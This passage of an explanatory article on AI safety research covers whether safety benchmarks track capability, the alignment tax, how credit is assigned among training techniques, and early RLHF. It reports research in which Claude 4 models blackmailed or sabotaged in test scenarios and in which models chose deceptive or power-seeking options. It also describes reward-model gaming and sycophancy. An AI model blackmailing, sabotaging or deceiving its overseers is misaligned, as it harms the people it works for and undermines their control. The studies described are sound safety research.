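| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 0.79; 0.62 |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Answering hard questions, as a test bed for supervising stronger models | GPQA; QuALITY | 0.78; 0.89 |
| Coping with older kinds of adversarial text | ANLI; AdvGLUE | 0.82; 0.66 |
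| Treating social groups alike | Discrim-Eval; CrowS-Pairs | 0.33; 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three types of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Restraint in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP, three subjects | −0.81 to −0.88 |

WMDP's scoring nearly guarantees the result in the last row, because it counts a correct answer about dangerous pathogens, for example, as unsafe, and more capable models get more answers right. The other rows are more informative. Models that knew more about ethics did not behave more ethically in the games. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability while tests of a model's tendencies may not, but they warn against trusting this or any other verbal distinction without measuring whether it holds.

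The bias benchmark BBQ has two kinds of question, and scores on them correlate differently with general capability. The first kind leaves out the information needed to answer, and the correct response is to say so. Scores on these questions had a correlation of −0.37 with capability. The second kind includes the information, and the correlation was 0.77, because these questions in effect test reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the second kind as a safety metric, even though BBQ's creators had presented it only for comparison with the first.

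Sometimes one can take the capability out of a metric. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often score this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For stated confidence *c* and the share *a* of answers that are right at that confidence, it splits into two terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a(1-a)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

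Suppose one model is right half the time and always assigns its answers 50% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, where the first term is the squared calibration error. A second model is right 95% of the time but always assigns 85% confidence. Its calibration is worse, but its Brier score is far better (lower), at 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. Across language models, doing well on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for the square root of the first term alone. The Brier score is still a reasonable way to compare calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy hardly changes.

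### Models of 2025 and 2026

The models in the 2024 sample all have downloadable weights and are now old. Eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for analysis. They compared how models ranked on every pair of benchmarks, rather than computing a capability score. Several kinds of safety benchmark (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour) correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capability were strongly negative. Accuracy on BBQ, which is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models, again tracked reasoning better than it tracked other measures of bias. The findings held separately for models released before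 and after October 2024.

Benchmarks may agree partly because researchers grade them in similar ways. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks that use a language model as the judge resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. A correlation with capability could therefore partly reflect a shared format, such as multiple choice.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the 2024 method. It uses a simpler capability score, the average of two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. For models released in 2024–25, this score correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When the researchers extended the panel to about 40 models in July 2026, the last two correlations became −0.16 and 0.34. The uncertainty ranges for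 both changes include zero, so it is not clear that newer models follow a different pattern.

Their results also show that small samples can mislead. With seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was only 0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

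Models with similar capability can differ widely in safety. o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had roughly equal capability scores, but they scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 on a safety scale where 1 means that a model never blackmailed or leaked. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate a phone, includes two models that are even closer in capability. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.0% of ordinary tasks and MobileAgent 3.5 completed 52.8%. When they took a relevant action at a risky moment, Claude chose the safe one 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%.

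The condition "when they took a relevant action" matters because, across eight agents, general performance correlated only 0.24 with choosing safely but 0.91 with taking any relevant action. An agent that gets stuck does no damage, so a poorly designed benchmark will count it as safe. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, scores a failed attempt as safe. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest, got the best AgentHarm score. A negative correlation between capability and safety scores can therefore mean that weak models are well behaved or only that they are incompetent.

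Results from other recent benchmarks differ on whether safety rises or falls with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general quality. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 and lowered the harm-avoidance score by 0.09. But *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that agents that follow instructions better also act more safely over long computer tasks. It excluded failed runs from the comparison, so incompetence does not explain that result.

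It also matters where the capability comes from. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave harmful requests to four sizes of Qwen3, a model that can reason at length before it answers or reply at once. They changed only that setting:

| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
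| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Reasoning made every model less safe, though the difference is small at 8 billion parameters. The larger models were mostly much safer, but that comparison is rougher because the two largest ran in a compressed form. Size and reasoning both make models more capable, but here they moved safety in opposite directions, so a single capability score would hide their separate effects.

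The 2024 result has held up best for tests of knowledge. For tests of what a model tends to do, the correlation with general capability varies with the benchmark, the set of models tested and the developer. A company that cites such a test therefore can't assume that capability does or doesn't explain its score.

### Does a gain that comes with scale count?

If safety progress means less harm, it doesn't matter what caused the reduction. A model that stops inventing drug doses because it has learned more medicine will hurt fewer people. A high correlation between safety scores and general capability is evidence only about whether the improvement required safety research.

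Ren and colleagues apply the "bitter lesson" to safety research. This is Rich Sutton's observation that AI methods which make use of growing computing power eventually overtake methods tuned to a fixed amount of it. They argue that safety researchers should leave any safety property that improves as models grow to the people who build bigger models, and should work on problems that scale leaves unsolved or makes worse. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post about their paper, adds a reason for urgency. If AI research becomes automated, the computing budget for safety may be small, and using it for what amounts to making models smarter would waste it.

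They don't conclude that capability makes AI safe overall. A more capable model may tell fewer falsehoods but also be more useful to someone building a weapon. Greater capability therefore lowers some probabilities in the risk sum introduced at the start and raises others.

The argument also holds only if the correlation continues and safety improves fast enough as capability grows. A rank correlation shows that stronger models tend to do better than weaker ones, but even the best model in the sample may be far from safe. Past correlations may also depend on safety work. A commenter on the post, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and so may have had more safety training. If every company stopped that training, the correlation could vanish. Picking models with more safety training could also artificially lower a benchmark's correlation.

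Co-author adamk agreed that the correlations do not show a causal link and may not persist, but called them a practical starting point for asking which problems will remain as models grow. On this view, the method works best among models trained with similar techniques. The base models have not been through behavioural fine-tuning, so they partly test shash42's explanation. Their correlations were similar, at 0.70 for TruthfulQA and −0.66 for sycophancy. Later safety training therefore probably doesn't explain most of the pattern in 2024, although it could explain more of it now.

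Another commenter, nostalgebraist, objected to the way the paper pairs correlation with slope, meaning how many points a safety score rises for each unit of capability. For an ordinary straight-line fit,

$$\text{slope} = r \times \frac{\text{spread of safety scores}}{\text{spread of capability scores}}$$

where *r* is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and the spreads are standard deviations. Suppose the five models score 20, 35, 50, 80 and 65 on benchmark X. Now suppose instead that they score 90.1, 90.2, 90.3, 90.5 and 90.4. The Spearman correlation is 0.9 both times, but in the second case nobody could advertise a bigger model as a safety breakthrough. Once one has the correlation, nostalgebraist argued, the slope adds only the spread of the scores, and it would be clearer to report that directly. Alternatively one could report the slope alone, since a benchmark is open to safetywashing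 if its score rises a lot with capability.

In reply, adamk said the team had used correlations mainly to have one standard measure, and had not thought very closely about which measure was better. Speaking personally, adamk agreed that the point is more naturally put in terms of spread. When scores hardly vary with capability, a method aimed at safety will usually stand out, even if the correlation is high. This seems to be a weakness in the paper's headline count, which sorts benchmarks by correlation alone.

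Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, rejects the separation. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak (2025) writes that "safety and alignment are AI capabilities", whether one thinks of them as preventing harm, following human intent or promoting well-being. He argues that as companies give AI more consequential work, safety becomes part of being useful, and they will pay for it. If he is right, we should expect safety and capability to be correlated, and the correlation is no reason to stop counting a result as a safety advance.

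The first of Barak's six thoughts is that AI safety will not be solved on its own. Barak compares it with aviation, where everybody wanted safe flights, but it still took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of about 100. AI is moving faster than aviation did and has no single outcome to track, such as safe landings. Barak therefore wants a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to always go to safety.

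The two sides disagree less about what to do than their slogans suggest. Barak denies that capabilities arrive without effort, and he is surely right, since companies also train models specifically to write code. adamk and colleagues say the ideal is to find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that each new model inherits them. If such a method succeeded and everyone adopted it, the benchmark it was built for would start to correlate with capability, and someone looking at the correlations later might mistake a success of safety research for a by-product of scale. (Whether RLHF, the best-known method of this kind, also sped up AI development is a separate dispute.) The correlation is therefore more useful for choosing what to work on next than for assigning credit for past progress.

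### The alignment tax

One can also run the check in the other direction, and ask whether a safety method makes the model less capable. Researchers call such a loss the alignment tax or safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it for reasoning models as the drop in reasoning performance *J* from the original model θ₀ to the safety-trained model θ, or zero if there is no drop:

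$$\text{tax} = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch with and without synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. All the models then went through the same later training. When given a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained without these documents chose the misaligned option in 34% of test scenarios, while the model that had seen them throughout chose it in 9%.

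The average score on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49% to 45%, or to 47% when the researchers added the documents only near the end of pretraining. They call this a minimal tax. That seems fair for the late version, but the other version's four-point average drop includes 11-point drops on two benchmarks, one on everyday physical reasoning and one on school science, while instruction-following did not change. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training runs, so nobody knows how much of the difference is due to chance. A model whose training text was only filtered to remove discussion of misaligned AI lost one point on average and five on a single benchmark.

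This kind of experiment also addresses the doubt about the invented laboratory. The models given the extra documents were, if anything, less capable than the ordinary one, so greater capability cannot explain their better choices. Incompetence also seems an unlikely explanation, since each scenario offered two options and a confused model would presumably pick the bad one about half the time. The laboratory can run the same kind of test by training one fixed base model on its honesty data and measuring both honesty and capability before and after.

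A large tax can also cancel a method's benefit, because a company losing customers to a more capable rival may not use the method. *Alignment Pretraining* counts difficulty of implementation as part of the tax for this reason. Researchers can reduce the tax in several ways, such as keeping the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning frozen during safety training. Ulurmak and Kurban find that the size of the tax depends on how researchers train and test, and see no reason to assume that some loss is unavoidable. A loose capability check, like the one on the automated researchers' methods, can miss a sizeable tax.

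## Finding out which technique caused an improvement

Two of the models in *Alignment Pretraining* differ in little except some training documents about well-behaved AI, so it is fairly clear that those documents made one of them behave better. Companies don't release models in pairs like that. Between versions, they may change the pretraining text, the fine-tuning data, the written principles, the filters around the model and the model's size, and any of these could affect its behaviour.

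Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, got the best scores of any model so far on the company's behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. The model also codes better than its predecessor and costs 40% less to run. But according to its system card, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared in tests of coding and computer-use agents without Anthropic's production safeguards. One change to the training might have produced both the high audit scores and the low refusal rate, or several changes might have had opposing effects.

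System cards contain little information about which technique caused an improvement. The training section of the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes training on web text, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models, followed by fine-tuning towards the values in Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written principles for the model). It gives no amounts and names no fine-tuning datasets. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful difference between that section and the one in the next version's card.

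Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, so whether there is an improvement to explain depends on which predecessor it is compared with.

The cards are more informative about things Anthropic can switch on and off after training. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained network with different safeguards, so if only one of them helps with a request about a dangerous virus, the safeguards are the reason. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with safety instructions in the system prompt, the text a model receives before each conversation on Anthropic's website. In June, Anthropic had largely addressed some of Mythos 5's shortcomings by editing the system prompt, leaving changes to training for later releases.

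Anthropic also gives some outside evaluators versions of a model with and without harmlessness training. Comparing them is close to an ablation of that whole stage of training, so it can't show which dataset within the stage caused an improvement.

### Four ways to assign credit

Suppose a model fails a safety test 40% of the time. A laboratory applies techniques A and B together, and the rate falls to 18%. There are four common ways to work out what A contributed to the 22-point gain:

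- Add A alone to the untreated model and see how far the rate falls.
- Remove A from the full set and see how far the rate rises. This is the usual ablation.
- Train a model with every combination, which researchers call a factorial design. Two techniques need four models, and *n* techniques need 2ⁿ.
- Use the results for every combination to calculate A's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the techniques.

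The last method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Let *N* be the full set of *n* techniques, and let *v*(*S*) be the number of points by which a subset *S* lowers the failure rate. The Shapley value of technique *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

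The square bracket is what *i* adds when the techniques in *S* are already there. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those techniques come before *i*. With two techniques there are only two orders, so the formula reduces to

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(AB) - v(B)\big]$$

Suppose A and B are honesty datasets that train much the same behavior. Either one alone lowers the failure rate from 40% to 20%, and both together lower it to 18%, so they are substitutes. A lowers the rate by 20 points if it is added first and by 2 points if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, which is 11 points.

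A second case tests whether a coding model warns its user about security holes. A trains the model to notice holes, and B trains it to report what it notices. The rate of missed warnings stays at 40% with either technique alone and falls to 18% with both, so the techniques are complements. A's Shapley value is the average of the reduction it brings without B (0 points) and with B (22 points), which is again 11 points.

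| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with neither | 40% | 40% |
| With A alone | 20% | 40% |
| With B alone | 20% | 40% |
| With both | 18% | 18% |
| Credit to each, by adding it alone | 20 points | 0 points |
| Credit to each, by removing it | 2 points | 22 points |
| Credit to each, by Shapley value | 11 points | 11 points |
| Interaction | −18 points | +22 points |

The credits from the first two measures don't add up to the actual gain. For the substitutes, the credits from adding each technique alone sum to 40 points and those from removal sum to 4, but the actual gain is 22. Shapley values always add up to the actual gain, which is much of their appeal. But they are the same in both columns, even though the two laboratories should act very differently. The one with substitutes can drop either dataset to save money and lose only 2 points, while the one with complements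 would lose the whole gain.

In the first laboratory, the team behind A and the team behind B could each run a sound ablation and conclude that its own dataset was dispensable. If the laboratory then removed both datasets, the failure rate would go back to 40%. The 22-point gain is real, but it can't be credited to either technique alone. The two cases differ in the interaction in the last row, which is the joint gain minus the two solo gains. Giving each technique a single credit number leaves this interaction out.

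In the earlier example of the invented laboratory, the honesty data's credit by removal was only one point of the fall from 20% to 5%, because the newer base model scored 6% without it. Finding out what the data can do alone would require training the old base model on it. If that model also scored 6%, the data and the new base model would be substitutes. Each would be worth 14 points alone, 1 point by removal and 7.5 points by Shapley value, and it would be odd to call the honesty data a failure.

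### Why Claude stopped blackmailing

Kutasov and colleagues first asked why the Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail, and considered three explanations. The training in good behaviour might have rewarded something it shouldn't have, the training in other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. Nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chat without tools, so a model acting as an agent might have reverted to what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction in which AI systems turn on people.

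They favour the gap as the explanation. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training partly depended on the name. Further reinforcement learning also lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour, even in a model without the new alignment data. A faulty training signal should have raised it. But those runs used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they are better evidence against a faulty signal than against the second explanation, which concerns training for skills.

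Most of the repair experiments keep the model fixed, change the alignment data, and measure the average failure rate on three scenarios. The models were Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or their base models. They had finished pretraining before Anthropic published its blackmail study, so the study's description of the test could not have been in their pretraining data.

The comparison between transcripts with and without ethical reasoning is particularly well controlled. To get the reasoning, the researchers prompted Claude with an added instruction, such as to be transparent and leave final decisions to humans, then deleted the instruction before training. They also discarded every transcript in which the assistant gave in to the temptation, so both datasets showed the same good conduct and differed mainly in the reasons given for it. The results were similar when the researchers cut all the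 datasets to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

With the full recipe for the advice conversations, their most efficient dataset, the failure rate was about 1%. When they skipped the step in which Claude improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. It was 19%, as mentioned earlier, when they skipped rewriting the answers.

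Kutasov and colleagues write that this rewriting step accounts for a 19-fold reduction. That is correct if we measure credit by removing the step, but nobody can add the step alone, because there would be no answers to rewrite. The untreated model failed 22% of the time, and the draft answers alone lowered that by about 3 percentage points. The two steps are much closer to complements than to substitutes.

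The advice conversations and the larger set of test-like temptations look more like substitutes. Each brought the rate to about 1%, so a model trained on both would probably score about the same as a model trained on either one. That holds only for this test, since training on the advice data gave better results on the broader audit.

A second group of experiments changed the text the model was trained on before any chat training. The researchers had Claude write articles, podcast transcripts and other documents about its constitution, as well as stories about AI characters who behave well. They trained a base model on these documents and then on ordinary chat data, and trained a control on the same chat data alone. With a large, well-made set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

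The stories seem to have their own effect. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut blackmail and similar failures by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although many were about situations as ordinary as a difficult conversation with a user. The researchers wrote the stories to show characters with good mental health, who set boundaries and stay calm under criticism. They don't know whether the characters' mental health matters, or whether any story about a kind AI would work as well.

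To see whether such gains last, they prepared four versions of a small Claude model and put each through reinforcement learning:

| Version | Documents about the constitution | Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Generic |
| 2 | Yes | Generic |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality data on harmlessness |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's values |

The documents' advantage persisted after the reinforcement learning, and Kutasov and colleagues report that each strengthened the other's effect. Comparing versions 1 and 2 isolates the effect of the documents. But no version got the high-quality fine-tuning without the documents, so the experiment can't show how much that fine-tuning would achieve alone, or whether it interacts with the documents. And because the reinforcement learning again targeted harmlessness, the experiment doesn't show whether the gains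 would survive other kinds of training.

Another experiment kept the users' messages in the training tasks the same but added descriptions of tools that the tasks did not require, and made the system prompts more varied. The model then improved somewhat faster on the three scenarios. The tasks changed so little that it is hard to think of another explanation, but the tool descriptions and system prompts changed together, so either might have caused the faster improvement.

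None of this shows how much each technique contributed to the models that Anthropic released. By the time Kutasov and colleagues published, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test, on which Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. These models were trained in at least two ways. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic trained on temptations resembling the test. From Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, it used the techniques above, together with what the researchers call "more prosaic improvements" to its data, training tasks and rewards. The test is also poorly suited to ablations once every model's blackmail rate is zero, because if several techniques are each enough to prevent blackmail, removing one would leave the rate at zero.

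### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained the models in *Alignment Pretraining* from scratch, so they could test causes that come before any fine-tuning. They trained one model on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage known as midtraining. For a second model, they used the same kind of text but filtered out nearly all discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents, and repeated other documents to keep the total the same. They trained a third on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced with a dilemma choose the harmful option. The fourth model's synthetic documents showed AI systems choosing the good option instead. A fifth model combined the filter with the good examples.

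The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. They had based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and wrote the synthetic documents to match those. The other 1,503 came from textbook material, with no matching documents. The fine-tuning that followed, the same for every model, used about 2 million conversations and some 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action:

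| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After fine-tuning, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus aligned AI | 4% | 4% | 7% |

(The last column is for models told to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

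The third model is a good control for the fourth because it was trained on just as much extra text about AI systems in the same dilemmas. What lowered the rate to 9% must therefore be how the AI systems behaved in that text, rather than the amount of it. The textbook questions show that the fourth model had not just memorised answers, but this control is limited because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option form. The filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as alarming discussion, so its 14-point benefit can't be attributed only to the absence of examples of AI behaving badly.

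Four of these models cover every combination of using or omitting the filter and the good examples, so one can calculate Shapley values from real data. In the base models, the filter lowered the rate by 13.8 points alone and by 5.0 points when added to the good examples. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 9.4 points. The good examples lowered the rate by 35.5 points alone and by 26.7 points when added to the filter, for a Shapley value of 31.1. After fine-tuning, the Shapley values are 3.9 for the filter and 22.3 for the good examples.

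By this measure the two techniques are partial substitutes, and *Alignment Pretraining* concludes that the filter isn't worth the trouble once the good examples are included. But the measure is in percentage points, and a failure rate of 9% can fall by at most 9 points. In proportional terms, the filter removed 31% of the failures when used alone and 54% when added to the good examples, so on this scale the techniques strengthen each other. Points seem better for measuring how many failures the filter prevents, and proportions for predicting what it would do to a model with a different starting rate.

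The filter's measured effect also depends on the prompt. When the fine-tuned models got instructions for answering but no description of the AI they were supposed to be, adding the filter to the good examples raised the rate from 13.2% to 15.6%. Both this increase and the 2-point benefit in the table are small enough to be noise.

Fine-tuning can be treated as a technique too. The prompt closest to the one used for the base models describes the model simply as an AI assistant. With that prompt, fine-tuning lowered the ordinary model's rate from 45% to 41%, but raised the rate of the model with good examples from 9% to 12%. The improvement of about 4 points and the worsening of about 3 nearly cancel, so fine-tuning's Shapley value is close to zero. Anyone who saw only that value would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had no effect on either model.

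The researchers attribute the harm to a mismatch. Their good examples dealt with deception and the pursuit of power, while the safety data used in fine-tuning dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. That seems plausible, and it means the result isn't evidence against fine-tuning in general. The researchers didn't use the constitution-based methods or the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that large companies use.

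The benefit of the good examples persisted when the researchers trained the finished models on about 700 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, with misalignment rates barely changing. But fine-tuning on bad medical advice, reckless financial tips or dangerous sports recommendations made all the models broadly misaligned, regardless of their pretraining data.

The 21% is the strangest number in the table, because a model that had read a great deal about misbehaving AI behaved better after fine-tuning than one that had not. This may be because fine-tuning suppresses a behaviour more easily if the model already represents it clearly. But when the researchers added such documents only during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of the base model's training, the rate after fine-tuning was 42%, worse than the ordinary model's 34%. An experimenter who tried only one schedule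 could have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about whether these documents improve or worsen behaviour.

### Costs, noise and order

Each of these small models took about 20,000 hours of processor time, or roughly $35,000 at the researchers' assumed price. A full factorial design with five techniques needs 32 models and would cost about $1.1 million. With ten techniques, it needs 1,024 models and would cost nearly $36 million. Estimating Shapley values from a random sample of orders requires fewer models but loses some precision. Even so, a handful of full training runs of a leading company's largest model would be very expensive.

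Researchers therefore look for training stages that they can repeat with little compute. Kutasov and colleagues mostly fine-tuned on written examples because this let them try many datasets, although they report similar effects with the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They then tested the promising changes in a large run to see whether the expected improvement appeared. *Alignment Pretraining* found that adding the good examples only in a short extra stage, the last 1% of the base model's training, worked about as well after fine-tuning as including them throughout, at least for models told to be helpful, honest and harmless. Models that differ only in that stage can share all their earlier training, so testing many combinations takes far less compute.

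Most tables of results understate how much noise matters for small effects. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so two runs of the same recipe produce somewhat different models. The error bars in *Alignment Pretraining* cover eight ways of presenting each question, not repeated training runs. Chance could not plausibly explain the drop from 45% to 9%, but it might explain the 2 points that the filter added after fine-tuning.

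Suppose models trained with the same recipe have failure rates with a standard deviation σ of 2 points. The difference between two models then has a standard error of √2 × σ, or 2.8 points, so one ablation can't reliably detect the 2-point credit in the substitutes case. An interaction is calculated from four models, so its standard error is 2σ, or 4 points, which is small enough to detect an interaction of −18 but not one of −3. Factorial designs help because every model contributes to the estimate for every technique. With two techniques, the standard error of a Shapley value is σ, or 2 points.

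The order in which techniques are applied causes a different difficulty. The Shapley formula averages over the orders in which one could add techniques to a set, but it assumes that a given set always produces the same result. The documents about misbehaving AI showed that this isn't true of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification of good behaviour before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the specification they had read about. The contribution of fine-tuning may therefore be undefined unless one specifies the training that came before it. Treating every sequence as a separate recipe would be more accurate but would require many more models. Testing every subset of five techniques in one fixed order takes 32 models, whereas the full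 set of five alone has 120 possible orders.

Using small models to predict what will work on large ones is also risky. *Alignment Pretraining* tested two sets of stories featuring admirable AI characters, and both did much worse than documents about specific dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues found that stories helped Claude considerably. Perhaps a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't apply a lesson from a retold *Huckleberry Finn* to a decision about deceiving its developers, and a larger model can. The stories and the tests also differed, so model size may not explain the different results. In either case, a company that had screened techniques on the small model might have rejected one that works on its products. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale.

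Outsiders can't check any of this on the most widely used models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Researchers with access to a model's internals can sometimes trace a behaviour to something inside the network, but that doesn't by itself show which training data put it there. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies may get different results because of details that Anthropic hasn't documented.

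Open models make these experiments possible, but the causes can still be hard to identify. Tice, Radmard and colleagues also ran their test on OLMo-2 7B, a public model about the same size as theirs that was never trained on their synthetic documents. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, OLMo-2 7B chose the misaligned action 8% of the time, slightly less often than the 9% for their own model after they added the good examples.

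## How much credit human-feedback training deserves

Researchers measured how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) improved models. A company with enough money can test a technique by training one model with it and one without it. It is harder to tell how different things would be if the people who developed RLHF had worked on something else. Nobody can rerun the past ten years of AI without RLHF, so people have to argue about how much credit it deserves.

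### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The standard form of RLHF started with video games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score *r* that predicted the answers:

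$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%, and if it scores three points more, the chance is 95%. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the person's choice. With a one-point gap, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Training lowers the total loss, which moves the scores towards the order that people prefer.

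Ordinary reinforcement learning trained the agent to get high scores from the reward model while people compared new clips of the agent's latest behavior.

The method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks with 700 comparisons. Results were mixed on seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of one game, but in a driving game it beat an agent trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. People judged under 1% of what the agents did.

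In one experiment, researchers collected human comparisons only at the start of training. The agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. It was optimising a reward model that had captured only part of the goal.

### What InstructGPT measured

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

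First, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, so this is a cheap way to collect comparisons. The reward model's loss is the one from 2017, averaged over the pairs, with $y_w$ as the preferred answer to prompt *x* and $y_l$ as the other:

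$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the supervised model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{supervised}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{web text}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{new}}\big]$$

where π is the probability that a model gives to a piece of text. The β term is a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model. For example, if β is 0.1 and an answer has become 20 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points of reward. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. The γ term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text, which reduced the alignment tax on standard benchmarks.

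The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They preferred InstructGPT to the model that had been through only the supervised step 73% of the time.

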